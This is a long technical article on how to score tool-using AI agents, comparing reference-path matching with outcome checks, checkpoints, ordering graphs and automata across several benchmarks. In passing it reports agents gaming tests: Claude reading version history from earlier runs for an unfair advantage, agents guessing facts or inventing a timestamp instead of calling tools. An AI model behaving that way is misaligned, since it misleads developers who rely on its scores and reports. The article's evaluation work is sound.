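| Looks up the rate first | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Also checks a delivery date | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Also cancels one of the orders | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |

Any-order match correctly passes the first two runs. But it also passes the third, in which the agent cancels an order that the customer wanted to keep. Precision is lower for that run, but a harmless check of a delivery date lowers it by the same amount. A database comparison would catch the cancellation.

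Ignoring order also lets through bad runs when the order matters. If an agent has to check the refund policy before approving a refund, any-order match still passes one that approves the refund first and reads the policy afterwards. LangChain's subset mode lets through a different kind of bad run, the guessing run, because all four of its calls are in the reference path. It would also pass an agent that made no calls.

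None of these options accepts a substitute tool, because the alternative run still lacks some of the recorded calls even when order is ignored and extra calls are allowed. A developer could lower the pass mark on recall to 0.2, but an agent that called only find_customer would also pass.

A more careful matcher can treat reads and writes differently. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) scores each turn of a shopping conversation as

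turn score = matched calls / (expected calls + penalty for extra calls)

The penalty is small for extra reads and larger for unexpected changes to the shopping cart. When the agent calls the expected tool with different arguments, or makes a call that matches no expected call, a language model labels the call as justified or unjustified. This would distinguish the delivery-date check from a needless write. But if the euro task were one turn with the five recorded calls as the expected ones, the alternative run would score only 1/5, even with its search labeled as justified. Four expected calls would still be missing.

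The simplest check in Google's documentation, which tests only whether the agent used one named tool, does better on this task. If the developer names get_exchange_rate, the guessing run fails and the other three pass. Comparing final answers would then reject the run with the arithmetic error. This works because the developer named the one lookup that the guessing run skipped, and no other tool in the example supplies the rate. If the shop added a second currency tool, the check would reject sound runs that used only the new tool.

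### How often matching rejects valid runs

Few direct measurements exist of how often a matcher rejects valid runs. Measuring this requires someone to read the rejected runs and decide which were valid. Vaghasiya and colleagues list "trajectory lock-in" among the causes of the grading errors they found, but they do not count it separately. They also found BFCL runs that the grader ended before the agent could make a correction. *TOUMAII* does not estimate how many of its rejected calls are valid.

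Some benchmarks report both exact match with the reference path and the share of right answers. Comparing the two gives an indirect measure of how often correct runs take a different path. *NESTFUL* has about 1,860 tasks, and a program executes the model's calls and compares the result with the stored answer. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) reports both figures for ten models, on easy and hard queries.

| Model | Tasks | Exact match | Right answer |
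|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | NESTFUL | 28% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | NESTFUL | 29% | 60% |
| GPT5-mini | TRAJECT-Bench, hard parallel queries | 15.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude-4 | TRAJECT-Bench, hard parallel queries | 44.5% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek | TRAJECT-Bench, hard parallel queries | 43.9% | 45.8% |
| Claude-4 | TRAJECT-Bench, sequential queries | 81.9% | 81.3% |

GPT-4o got the right answer in 60% of the *NESTFUL* tasks but reproduced the reference path in only 28%. Requiring an exact match with that path would therefore reject more than half of the runs that got the right answer. Basu and colleagues suggest that the models may have reached the answer by other paths.

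Some of these runs may have been unsound. When Basu and colleagues let models work one step at a time, the better ones sometimes used their own knowledge instead of calling a tool, much as the guessing run does. The two *NESTFUL* measures are also not fully consistent. One model, xLAM-8x22b, matched the reference path in 17% of tasks but got the right answer in only 6%. That should be impossible, because the researchers kept only tasks whose reference path produces the stored answer. The scoring program probably handles a model's output differently for the two measures.

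The gap between the two columns is also a net figure:

right answers − exact matches = right answers without a match − matches with a wrong answer

For Claude-4 on sequential queries, the gap is slightly negative, so at least a few of its runs matched the reference path but gave a wrong answer, as the arithmetic-error run did. Such runs can make the gap smaller than the number of right answers that exact match rejected. Some of those right answers may be guesses, though, so the gap can also be larger than the number of valid runs rejected. Across the ten models, the gap ranges from about 2 to 22 points on hard parallel queries and from about 2 to 9 points on easy ones. The figures show that exact match can reject a large share of right answers, but the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the rate may not be the same for other benchmarks or current agents.

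### What happens when models train on a matching score

Developers also use these scores as rewards in training, where a model learns to repeat whatever scores well. In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen3-8B, with different rewards and tested it on tasks that need up to six calls. When the reward measured how closely the model's calls matched a reference path, the model solved 24% of four-step tasks and none of the five-step or six-step tasks. Their own reward checks that the calls are well formed, that they run without errors and that the answer is right, so it needs no reference path. With it, the model solved 90% of the five-step tasks and 90% of the six-step tasks.

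Punishing valid alternatives may have contributed to the matching reward's failure. The researchers conclude that it was the cause, but their experiment doesn't isolate its effect. When they removed the check for errors from their own reward, it failed in almost the same way, even though it had no reference path to match. The model solved 22% of four-step tasks and again none of the longer ones.

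Xu and colleagues found that a matching score can be useful as part of a reward. They combined it with a check of the final database and varied the weight of each. On BFCL, equal weights gave the best result (41.4%), and either part alone did worse. Their matching score was more forgiving than a plain comparison because they marked the arguments that do not affect correctness. The matching score may also have helped by grading tasks that only read data, which a database check cannot do.

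### When strict matching is the right test

LangChain recommends matching for well-defined workflows and says it is fast, cheap and deterministic, meaning that the same run always gets the same score. These are advantages over a language model as judge, but an answer match and a database comparison share them, so they don't favor a path check over an outcome check. A deterministic grader can also give the same wrong score every time, as exact match does for the alternative run. And someone has to keep the reference paths up to date. If the shop renamed get_order, the recorded solution would be out of date, though the correct total would still be €90.

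Strict matching works well when only one call can satisfy the request, as when a user asks a home assistant to turn off a particular device. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares two formats for writing tool calls, using 14 models and 309 BFCL test entries. It counts an entry as correct if every required call is present with the right parameters. This is a sensible standard for comparing formats because the model's task is to produce the call.

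The same standard is riskier in longer tasks. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) studies detectors that use a model's internal activity to identify tool errors. It labels a step as an error if the number, order, tools or arguments of the calls differ from what the benchmark requires, and it also counts unnecessary extra calls as errors. If some of those steps were valid, a detector that correctly did not flag them would be scored as missing errors.

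*Evaluation Criteria*, part of the guide to Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), makes exact match the default and lists three uses for path matching. One is high-precision tasks, in which a small change to a parameter or to the order of calls changes the outcome. An outcome check should usually detect that difference too, unless the difference is only in something the check does not cover.

Another use is checking that an agent follows a fixed workflow. Here the path is part of the requirement, but exact match is usually stricter than the requirement. For example, a rule that the agent must read the refund policy before approving a refund covers only two calls, but under exact match every other call in the run must also match the reference. In-order match with a reference list of just those two calls is closer to the rule, but it allows extra calls, so an agent that approves the refund,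 reads the policy and then approves the refund again would pass.

The third use is regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after an update to see whether anything has changed. Exact match suits this well if a mismatch leads a developer to look at the run instead of counting as a failure. Suppose one update to the shop's agent turned the reference run into the alternative run, and another turned it into the guessing run. The test would report a change in both cases, and a developer who read the two records would keep the first update and reject the second.

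## Why do most benchmarks rank on results and use paths for diagnosis?

Benchmark designers tend to rank agents by outcome and use the path to explain failures. This is because a false alarm in a public ranking lowers an agent's place, whereas one in a regression test only takes a developer a few minutes to read. Wu and colleagues compared 14 earlier agent benchmarks and found that all of them score outcomes and nine have no process score. They were arguing for a new benchmark and counted strictly. For example, they gave TheAgentCompany no credit for its subtask checkpoints, but the overall preference for outcome scores is still clear.

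*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) is a large example of this design. Its 1,000 tasks use real services, such as search engines and databases, that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Each task lists 4.7 required facts on average. A language model reads only the final answer and scores each fact 1, 0.5 or 0. The agent passes a task if the average is at least 0.75, and the headline score is the share of tasks passed. Each task also has a reference path, used to check that the task can be solved and to diagnose failures, but "never for pass/fail scoring".

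### The argument for ranking on results

Users mostly want the result. The customer in the euro task wants €90 and doesn't care which search tool found the orders. The path matters more to users when the agent talks to them, because the conversation is then part of the service. For support agents, Anthropic suggests checking that the ticket is resolved, that the conversation took fewer than ten turns and that the tone was appropriate.

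A designer can usually specify a result without foreseeing every path to it. For the euro task, the designer writes down one number, although the five recorded calls alone can be made in ten valid orders. But the designer still has to foresee every acceptable result. In one MCP-Atlas task, a user asks for the abstract of a paper on advertising, and for the date and locality of the company's campaign with the highest engagement rate. Three campaigns tie at 15%, and the five listed facts cover all three. If an agent identifies the paper, gives the abstract and reports only one of the campaigns, it gets full marks on two facts and at most half marks on the other three. Its coverage is then at most (2 + 3 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.7, and it fails. That may be fair, since the user would want to know about the tie, but the user asked for one campaign. An outcome check in τ²-bench also rejected an unforeseen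 result, Claude Opus 4.5's cabin upgrade.

The correct result may also change while the benchmark is in use. *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by running two agents at the same time on each of 101 tasks with live data. One follows a plan that the researchers have checked, while the agent being tested can choose its own steps. A language model compares the two outputs. The plan supplies the correct answer at that moment, much as τ-bench's recorded writes supply the goal state.

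The main reason to leave the path out of a ranking is that a path score can unfairly penalize methods the designers didn't foresee, such as the search in the alternative run. Designers can reduce this unfairness by limiting the available tools. *TRAJECT-Bench* keeps only one of several tools that do the same job, so that each task has one expected path. But this design is a weaker test of how well agents choose between overlapping tools, which they often have to do at work. The fairness objection also applies only to scores that compare a run with a recorded path, so it doesn't rule out a path score that accepts every valid path.

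Checking results also often takes less computation than checking paths, at least when a program can do it. The advantage shrinks when a language model has to read the answer. MCP-Atlas makes a separate judging call for every listed fact, or about 4,700 calls per agent. Scoring paths does not always add much computation, either. Wu and colleagues found that it used about 21% more input tokens than running the agents alone. Results do seem somewhat easier to grade consistently. When Yin and colleagues compared their LLM judge with human experts on 30 tasks, agreement was above 0.85 for results and above 0.78 for paths, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

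Finally, if a leaderboard rewarded the five recorded calls, developers could raise their rank by training agents to make those calls, even where one search would do. Anthropic similarly warns that if a team tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should, the agent may end up searching for almost everything.

Outcome scores create bad incentives too. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs. Selecting training runs by process score can also improve results. Wu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 5,000 recorded runs with correct outcomes, chosen either at random or for their high process scores. Training on the high-scoring runs gave better average outcome scores at every model size, for example 0.410 against 0.326 for the smallest model and 0.637 against 0.551 for the largest. Their process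 score rewards useful steps without requiring a recorded sequence, so the worry about imitation is strongest for scores based on a reference path.

### What AI companies recommend

Anthropic's January 2026 guidance describes checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls as a common instinct that makes tests too rigid, and says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Other parts of the guidance do use the path. Anthropic recommends partial credit, so that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund scores higher than one that fails immediately. Verifying a customer may change nothing in the database, so the grader would have to check the path to award that credit. An illustrative set of graders for a refund task also lists three required calls, which verify the customer's identity, process a refund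 of at most $100 and send a confirmation.

Anthropic also tells developers to read the records of many runs. When a run fails, the path in its record shows whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution.

Google's developer guidance, *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), recommends complementing end-to-end benchmarks with small tests of single actions, because developers can see a benchmark score move by a few percentage points and have no idea why. In its example, a test checks that an agent calls the web search tool when asked about the current weather in Mountain View. The guidance accepts strict checks for simple tasks with one best solution. For complex tasks, it advises developers to "avoid enforcing a rigid tool sequence" and to check instead, for example with an LLM judge, whether the agent's steps solved the problem successfully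 and safely. It also advises against blocking a code change because of one failed run, since agents vary from run to run.

Other Google material gives the path more weight. Google Cloud offers both response and trajectory scores, and Google's tutorial *Evaluating Agents with ADK* sets a pass mark of 0.8 for the tool-call path and 0.5 for the response. If a developer copied these settings and kept ADK's exact-match default, the alternative run would fail despite its correct answer.

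OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes assigning scores and labels to the full record of an agent's run. It recommends using them to find errors, compare changes, catch regressions and understand why an agent succeeds or fails.

### Why an unfair score can still be useful

Suppose a matcher accepts only sound paths but rejects some of them because they are unfamiliar. Then

path score = share of sound runs − share of sound runs rejected as unfamiliar

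Suppose 90% of agent A's runs are sound and 80% of agent B's are, but A uses unfamiliar methods more often. The matcher rejects sound runs that make up 30% of A's total and 10% of B's. A scores 60% and B scores 70%, so the worse agent ranks first.

Suppose an update raises A's share of sound runs from 90% to 95% and leaves its methods unchanged. Its score rises from 60% to 65%. Both scores are 30 points too low, so the five-point improvement is correct. The comparison is reliable only if the update doesn't change how often A uses unfamiliar methods. If the update led the shop's agent to use search_open_orders, the agent's score could fall although nothing had gone wrong.

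A path score can also show a developer which runs to check first. If 100 runs of the euro task all include find_customer, list_orders and get_order, but only 70 include get_exchange_rate, the developer can start with the other 30. Reading a few of those records would show whether the agent sometimes got the rate from another tool.

### Finding the step at which runs fail

Bandi and colleagues applied this kind of diagnosis to about 6,900 failed runs from 20 models. For each failure, a language model received the reference path, the agent's run, its final answer and the facts the answer missed, then chose a main cause from 11 categories. Four categories concern tool calls, such as choosing the wrong tool or making no call. The other seven concern understanding and reasoning, such as stopping too early or combining the retrieved facts incorrectly ("faulty synthesis"). These seven account for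 63.3% of the failures.

The table shows the pass rates of four models and three of the causes, as shares of each model's failures.

| Model | Pass rate | No tool call | Stopped early | Faulty synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 9.1% | 3.8% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.2% | 1.6% | 42.8% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6% | 3.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| o3 Pro | 44.5% | 40.1% | 17.2% | 4.5% |

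Gemini and Claude have almost the same pass rate but need different fixes. Over 1,000 tasks, about 93 Gemini runs stopped too early, compared with about 8 Claude runs. A rule that makes the agent check for missing information before it answers might help Gemini a great deal but Claude very little. o3 Pro often fails before it has gathered any evidence, so its developers would first look at how it decides whether to use tools.

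The diagnosis is less certain than the percentages suggest. Bandi and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's labels may lean towards the path that the task's author took, even though the judge is instructed to treat the reference path as one sufficient trail of evidence and not to penalise other valid plans. A mistaken label could lead a developer to examine the wrong step, but it cannot change the agent's pass rate.

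*TRAJECT-Bench*, which has 5,670 queries and 1,228 tools, narrows down the cause of a failure by changing how a task is worded while keeping the required tool calls the same. Many of its tasks come in a simple version that states what the user wants directly and a hard version that only hints at it, for example by asking for hotels "with good record" instead of hotels sorted by review score. Besides exact match and answer accuracy, the benchmark measures inclusion, which is the share of the required tools that the agent selected, and usage, which tests whether the arguments are right.

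| Claude-4, parallel queries | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Required tools selected (inclusion) | 85.5% | 66.8% |
| Correct arguments (usage) | 83.9% | 79.4% |
| Correct final answer | 90.5% | 51.7% |

Accuracy drops by almost 39 points. The share of required tools that the model calls drops by 19 points and the argument score by less than 5, so the model mainly struggles to work out from the hints which tools it needs. Accuracy alone would not distinguish this from trouble filling in the arguments.

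Another experiment in *TRAJECT-Bench* traces a fault to the search program that picks tools for the model. Developers often use such a program when there are too many tools to list in a prompt. When one program chose 20 tools from the right domain, Claude-4's accuracy hardly changed on simple queries but fell to 26.4% on hard ones. The program had found only 58.5% of the required tools, so the model was often not given the tools it needed. A developer who looked only at the final answers might have tried to improve the model instead of the search.

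The benchmark also shows how performance changes with task length, with the steepest fall in exact match between three and five tools. The failures included confusing similar tools, such as the search functions of Spotify and YouTube Music, and making unnecessary calls. One model requested every airport code in the world when the user wanted information about the airport in Zurich. That call wastes time, but the answer may still be right, so it makes more sense to report the call to the developer than to fail the run because of it.

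Yin and colleagues keep their result and path scores apart. Their LLM judge gives the result and the trajectory each a mark s from 1 to 5, which they convert to a scale from 0 to 1 with

normalised mark = (s − 1) / 4

The task success rate is the share of results that get the full mark of 1. The average result score is the mean mark for results, including partial credit, and the average trajectory score is the mean mark for paths. GPT-5 did best in the 2025 tests, with a success rate of 58.4% and an average result score of 73.0%. Its failed tasks therefore earned about 35% of the available marks on average, so many of them were partly right.

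Their error analysis again points to different remedies for different models. The most common fault in the strongest models, affecting 16% to 25% of tasks, was a call with valid arguments that did not fit the request, such as a search for the wrong thing. Llama-3.3-70B failed 48% of tasks because it wrote malformed calls that the tools could not read. Yin and colleagues suggest this older model had little training on MCP. Examples of correctly written calls might fix its problem but would do little for the strongest models.

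### How closely good paths go with good results

If successful runs always had good paths and failed runs always had bad ones, the choice of score would hardly matter. Wu and colleagues tested the connection with *ClawTrack*. Their LLM judge scores each step of a run on whether it serves the goal (g), how efficient it is (e), how well it uses the available information (i) and whether the agent checks its results (v):

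step score = g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

The process score is the average over all steps. Each step's score is multiplied by g, so a step in the wrong direction scores zero, however efficient it is.

In a correlation analysis of the four parts of the score, covering 13,641 runs, process quality correlated with task success at 0.466. Squaring the correlation gives 0.22, so either measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. The average process scores of passed and failed runs differed by 0.945 standard deviations. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen passed run would have a better process score than a randomly chosen failed run about 75% of the time. The plots of 100 passed and 100 failed runs also show that the two groups' process scores overlap.

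In one of the failed runs, the agent's early steps served the goal and used the information well, but it rarely checked its work and delivered an output it had not verified. The task score was zero, but a developer can see from the step scores that the agent's search was sound and that the missing checks need attention. However, a correlation between process scores and success does not show that process scores add information once a run's outcome and cost are known.

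Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long tasks in 32 applications, with 22 models and three runs of each task. In 515 combinations of model and task, some runs succeeded and others failed. Lee had no need of an expert's reference path. For each task, he collected the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models, and measured how closely a run kept to them:

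adherence = number of tools in both sets / number of tools in either set

Successful runs had higher adherence than unsuccessful ones, by an average of 0.060 across the 488 combinations with enough data (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). The difference was close to zero in the first half of the run and became clear only towards the end. After an agent used a tool outside the shared set, the chance that its next call was also outside the set rose by 22.7 percentage points.

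Lee interprets departing from the shared tools as a cause of failure. The evidence supports a link, but the departure may also be a symptom, because an agent already in trouble is likely to try unusual tools. This would also produce a gap that appears late. In some cases, not using a tool is almost the same thing as failing. In Lee's example, the successful run fetches some data, writes a file and finishes in six steps. The failed run makes the same first five choices, then switches to a different fetching tool and never writes the file. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run could cause both low adherence and failure, and proposes an experiment that would steer runs back towards the shared tools.

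Adherence is also too coarse to grade a single run. The successful run had higher adherence than the average failed run in only 59.8% of the combinations. In the euro task, if the shared set were the four tools in the reference path, the run that guessed would score 3/4, while the run that took a sound alternative path would score 1/5.

Lee also discusses tasks with several distinct solutions. If half of the successful runs use a web search and half call a service directly, the shared set may contain only the few tools that both methods need. He argues that this makes his test conservative, because it weakens the measured link between adherence and success. That argument is reasonable for the average result, but not for an individual run that uses a less common method. If 60% of successful runs used the web search, its tools would enter the shared set, and successful runs that called the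 service directly would look like departures from it.

Lee proposes monitoring adherence during a run and restarting runs that score low. He estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. The estimate comes from a statistical model and assumes that a restarted run reaches the adherence of successful runs. Such a monitor could raise the success rate on average while interrupting some agents that had found another valid path.

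### The case for putting the path in the headline

Critics of outcome rankings can accept that path scores are imperfect and still object that success rates hide important differences. NVIDIA's developer guidance gives the example of two agents that reach the same answer, one with three precise tool calls and the other after dozens of irrelevant steps. An outcome ranking scores them equally. The designer has made a value judgement by giving the differences between their paths no weight. Publishing the path scores in an appendix does not remove that judgement, because many readers will see only the ranking.

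MCP-Atlas's headline score can hide an agent's errors. The judge's instructions allow numbers within 5% of the listed value to count as correct. If the true rate were 0.92, the guessing agent's €90 would be within 5% of the correct €92. The instructions also allow the judge to require more precision for a sum of money, which it might do, but otherwise the agent would pass with a wrong rate and a wrong total.

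A benchmark can measure some of these differences without judging the path, for example by reporting time and cost beside the success rate. In MCP-Atlas, GLM-5.1 took 149 seconds per task on average, about twice as long as Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, for a broadly similar pass rate. Repeated runs can also show how consistently an agent succeeds. In Lee's data, grok-4-fast and o3 each succeeded in about 19% of single runs, but o3 solved 10.3% of its tasks in all three runs, compared with 5.7% for grok-4-fast. However, neither time nor repetition would reliably expose the guessing run.

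Including the path in the headline score requires value judgements of its own. *ClawTrack* passes a run only if its outcome score is at least 0.75 and its process score is at least 0.60, so a run with an outcome score of 0.95 would still fail if its process score were 0.59. Those thresholds are value judgements, and so is the decision to count efficiency twice as much as checking results. A hospital might prefer the opposite weights.

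Ranking by outcome avoids these choices, but it is a good guide to quality only if unsound paths are rare among passing runs or do little harm. Designers can't tell whether that is true from outcomes alone, so they have to inspect the paths of successful runs as well as failed ones. MCP-Atlas diagnoses only runs that score below its pass mark, so it doesn't diagnose runs that pass by guessing the right answer.

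## How can a path be scored when many paths are valid?

To find unsound paths among passing runs, a designer needs a score that accepts the alternative run in the euro task but rejects the guess. Matching against the five recorded calls rejects the alternative run and accepts the guess. Researchers have tried at least six approaches to this problem that differ mainly in how much someone has to foresee before the test begins.

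### Keeping several reference paths

A designer can record several solutions and give each run its best score against any of them. If R₁ to Rₖ are the reference paths and A is the agent's path, then

path score = the highest of match(A, R₁), …, match(A, Rₖ)

Any of the earlier comparisons can serve as the match. Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis (2025), in *CORE*, a method unrelated to CORE-Bench, use one based on edit distance. The edit distance L is the smallest number of calls that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one path into the other. For paths of n and m calls,

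path correctness = 1 − 2L / (n + m + L)

The alternative run needs four edits to match the five recorded calls, so it scores 1 − 8/11, or 0.27, when those calls are the only reference path. If the designer adds the run's two calls as a second reference path, the run scores 1.

The guessing run is one insertion away from the recorded path and scores 0.80. A run that makes all five calls and also checks a delivery date scores 0.83. The scores are almost equal, although the agent lacked a fact it needed in the first run and merely looked up an extra one in the second.

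The list of references also grows quickly. The five recorded calls have ten valid orders and the alternative run's two calls have two, so this small task needs 12 reference paths, not counting retries or extra reads. *Beyond the Final Answer* calls annotating every valid path prohibitively expensive. A designer who writes the list by hand will usually leave out some valid paths, and runs that take them lose marks. AgentLens instead builds its reference from passing runs.

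### Recording only the order that matters

A graph can replace many lists that differ only in order. Each required call is a node, and an arrow from u to v means that u must come before v. A run passes if the grader can match every node to a call so that

position of u < position of v, for every arrow from u to v

The euro task needs three arrows. One runs from find_customer to list_orders, and the other two run from list_orders to the two get_order calls. No arrow touches get_exchange_rate, because the agent can look up the rate at any time. This five-node graph accepts all ten valid orderings of the recorded calls.

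In-order match and any-order match are the two extremes of this method. A graph that links all the calls in a single chain gives in-order match, and a graph without arrows gives any-order match. The designer can choose anything in between, but a missing arrow can make the scorer accept a bad order, and an unnecessary one can make it reject a good order.

Like in-order match, the graph wrongly passes an agent that approves a refund both before and after reading the refund policy. To catch this, the designer has to forbid approving a refund before reading the policy.

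As long as the nodes are calls to particular tools, the alternative run fails however the arrows are arranged, because it never calls find_customer.

### Checkpoints and forbidden actions

A checkpoint is an effect that every valid path must produce or a piece of information that it must obtain. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Apple, uses checkpoints called milestones and adds minefields, which are events that must not happen. It has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools, many of them for the contacts, messages, reminders and settings of a simulated phone.

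In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. It has four milestones:

1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent calls search_contacts with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls send_message with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message to exactly the right number, with roughly the expected text, after milestone 3.

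The agent may try to send the message first, get a connection error, turn the service on and try again. The failed attempt does not lower its score.

The grader keeps a snapshot of the databases after every turn. It compares each milestone with each snapshot and gives the pair a similarity between 0 and 1. For a setting or a phone number the comparison is exact, while for the text of a message it measures the overlap in wording. The grader then assigns milestones to turns in the way that gives the highest average similarity without breaking the required order. With m milestones,

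milestone score = highest possible value of (sum of the m similarities) / m

final score = milestone score if the run touches no minefield, otherwise 0

Minefields mostly test whether an agent recognises that it can't do a task. In one scenario the agent has no tool for getting the current time, so any call to timestamp_diff, which calculates the time between two moments, must contain an invented value. GPT-4 made up the time, called the tool and scored 0 for the run.

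The average gives partial credit, which helps with diagnosis. One GPT-4o run ran out of turns, but it had met the milestones for fixing the phone's settings and requesting the current location. A developer can see that the agent understood the problem and needs to solve it in fewer turns. The average is less convincing as a measure of success. An agent that switches on the service and finds the contact, but never sends the message, scores 0.5 for meeting two of the four milestones, even though it hasn't done what the user asked.

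Milestones 2 and 3 also name particular tools, which could penalise an agent that finds another way. Lu and colleagues reduce this risk by giving each domain one search tool that covers every kind of search. The method's fairness therefore depends partly on the choice of tools, as it does in *TRAJECT-Bench*.

One expert wrote each scenario's starting state, request and milestones, and a second acted as the agent to check whether the task was feasible. They then ran at least four rounds of tests with several models. They saved some work by reusing milestones for reworded versions of the same request. Lu and colleagues say that writing milestones still takes deep knowledge of the tools and many iterations, and that this limits how far the benchmark can grow.

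Reading a document can also be a forbidden event. *GroundEval* (2026) lets a designer specify which evidence an agent may use and up to what date. If the agent uses a document from 12 March to answer a question about 5 March, the program records a violation even if the answer is true. The scoring does not use a language model.

### Having a program write the checkpoints

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) automates most of the task writing. One language model looks at the tools on a set of live MCP servers and proposes a realistic goal, which an agent then pursues on those servers. If the agent succeeds, another model, the distiller, turns the record of the run into a task with checkpoints. A program then scores the recorded run against those checkpoints and discards the task if any are unmet.

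The distiller writes two kinds of checkpoint. A tool checkpoint lists one or more interchangeable tools, and the agent must call one of them successfully, sometimes with particular arguments. A value checkpoint requires certain text to appear in a tool's result or in the agent's final message. A run passes if it meets every checkpoint, follows any required order and touches no minefield.

In one task, a user wants to compare Apple, Microsoft and Google. The recorded run used the download tool to fetch a year of share prices. The checkpoint for this step accepts either download or get_price_history, as long as the agent requests one year of data. The other tool checkpoints cover ticker information, quarterly earnings and two kinds of financial statement, and the agent can meet them in any order.

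The released collection has 4,651 tool checkpoints:

| Interchangeable tools listed | Checkpoints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,930 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 575 | 12.4% |
| 3 | 93 | 2.0% |
| 4 or more | 53 | 1.1% |

15.5% of the checkpoints accept two or more tools. The rest accept only one, either because no other tool does the job or because the distiller overlooked one that does. Kamiński and colleagues audited 100 tasks by hand and found that all 67 listed alternatives were equivalent, but they did not measure how many alternatives were missing from the lists.

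In a separate experiment, the researchers used four language models to judge whether the agent had achieved the same effect with another tool in 4,500 failed tool checkpoints. The answer was yes in 4.9% to 5.7% of cases. The rate was highest, at 9.8%, in tasks built around similar tools on the same server. If these judgments are right, missing alternatives explain only a small share of the failed tool checkpoints. But one wrongly failed checkpoint is enough to fail a run, so the share of affected runs could be higher.

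The benchmark's replay of recorded results restricts the agent more than its lists of acceptable tools do. When the researchers repeated old calls on the live servers, only 33% of 938 completed calls returned the same result, so they replay recorded results to give every model the same test. A call that closely resembles a recorded one gets the recorded result, and a call without a recorded counterpart gets an error. In the share-price task, the recorded run used download and never called get_price_history. Under the replay rule, an agent that chose get_price_history would get an error, although the checkpoint lists that tool as acceptable. Agents can take new routes only in the framework's live mode, which the published ranking doesn't use.

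Human reviewers checked all 750 results of one model, some of them more than once, which gave 975 verdicts:

| | Human passes the run | Human fails the run |
|---|---|---|
| **Program passes the run** | 488 | 26 |
| **Program fails the run** | 230 | 231 |

The program's passes are reliable, since the reviewers agreed with 95% of them, but the reviewers would also have passed half of the runs it failed. The program rejected 32% of the runs that a human approved. Kamiński and colleagues describe the scoring as deliberately conservative and the scores as lower bounds on what the agents can do. That is a fair reading of an individual score, but a rejection rate this high could also distort comparisons between agents if it differs from one to another, and the reviewers checked only one agent.

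Value checkpoints probably cause some of the false negatives. In the share-price task, the last checkpoint requires six terms in the final message, including "fundamentals" and "earnings". An agent that wrote about "quarterly profits" but never used "earnings" would fail, even if every figure were right. Across all the models, 49% of unmet checkpoints were value checkpoints, and the researchers acknowledge that some of these were unmet because the scoring is strict.

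### The four runs scored by checkpoints

The euro task needs two checkpoints. The agent must obtain the amounts of the two open orders, and it must obtain the exchange rate. A program can test both by looking for $40, $60 and 0.90 in the relevant fields of the tools' results, whichever tools returned them.

| Run | Order amounts obtained | Exchange rate obtained | Checkpoint score | Answer match |
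|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference run (€90) | yes | yes | 2 of 2 | pass |
| Alternative run (€90) | yes | yes | 2 of 2 | pass |
| Guessing run (€90) | yes | **no** | **1 of 2** | pass |
| Arithmetic-error run (€80) | yes | yes | 2 of 2 | **fail** |

The checkpoint score flags the guess and gives the alternative run full marks; none of the scores based on the reference path did both. The checkpoint score cannot detect the arithmetic error, because that agent obtained everything it needed. Requiring both a full checkpoint score and the right answer would pass only the two runs that are sound and correct.

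This works because the checkpoints describe facts rather than tool calls. If the designer had written "the agent calls get_order for both orders" instead, the alternative run would score 1 of 2, the same as the guess. A minefield that sets the score to zero after any write would fail the earlier run that also cancelled one of the customer's orders, while the run with the needless delivery-date check would keep its full marks.

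A checkpoint shows that the agent obtained a fact, but the agent may not have used it. An agent could look up the rate, ignore the result and multiply by a remembered 0.90. While the test rate is frozen at 0.90, neither score would reveal this. *ToolSandbox* partly addresses the problem with a check that looks for the output of one tool call in a later event. This helps when one call uses another's output, but in the euro task the agent uses the rate only in its own calculation.

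### Drawing every permitted move

Checkpoints leave most of the path unconstrained. When a call is safe at some steps but dangerous at others, a designer may want to specify which calls are allowed at each step. Michelakis and colleagues do this with a finite automaton, a diagram with a starting state, one or more end states, and arrows that show which calls are permitted in each state and which state they lead to.

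One of their tasks involves a farm rover that must water a plant. The accepted path is `unlock_safety`, `move`, `scan`, `open_valve`, `water` and `log`. The diagram has no arrow for calling `water` while the safety lock is on. If the agent makes that call, the program records it as harmful and leaves the automaton in its current state, so the agent can still recover. A call that changes nothing, such as a repeated reading, is a loop back to the same state. With loops, one small diagram can accept an unlimited number of paths, which no list of reference paths can do.

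For most of its scores, the program first shortens the run by removing the loops. It keeps the calls that moved the task forward and the harmful ones. Write N for the number of calls that remain, numbered from 0, and let hₖ be 1 if call k was harmful and 0 otherwise. CORE then computes five metrics:

- **Path correctness** is the edit-distance score given above, taken against the closest accepted path without loops.
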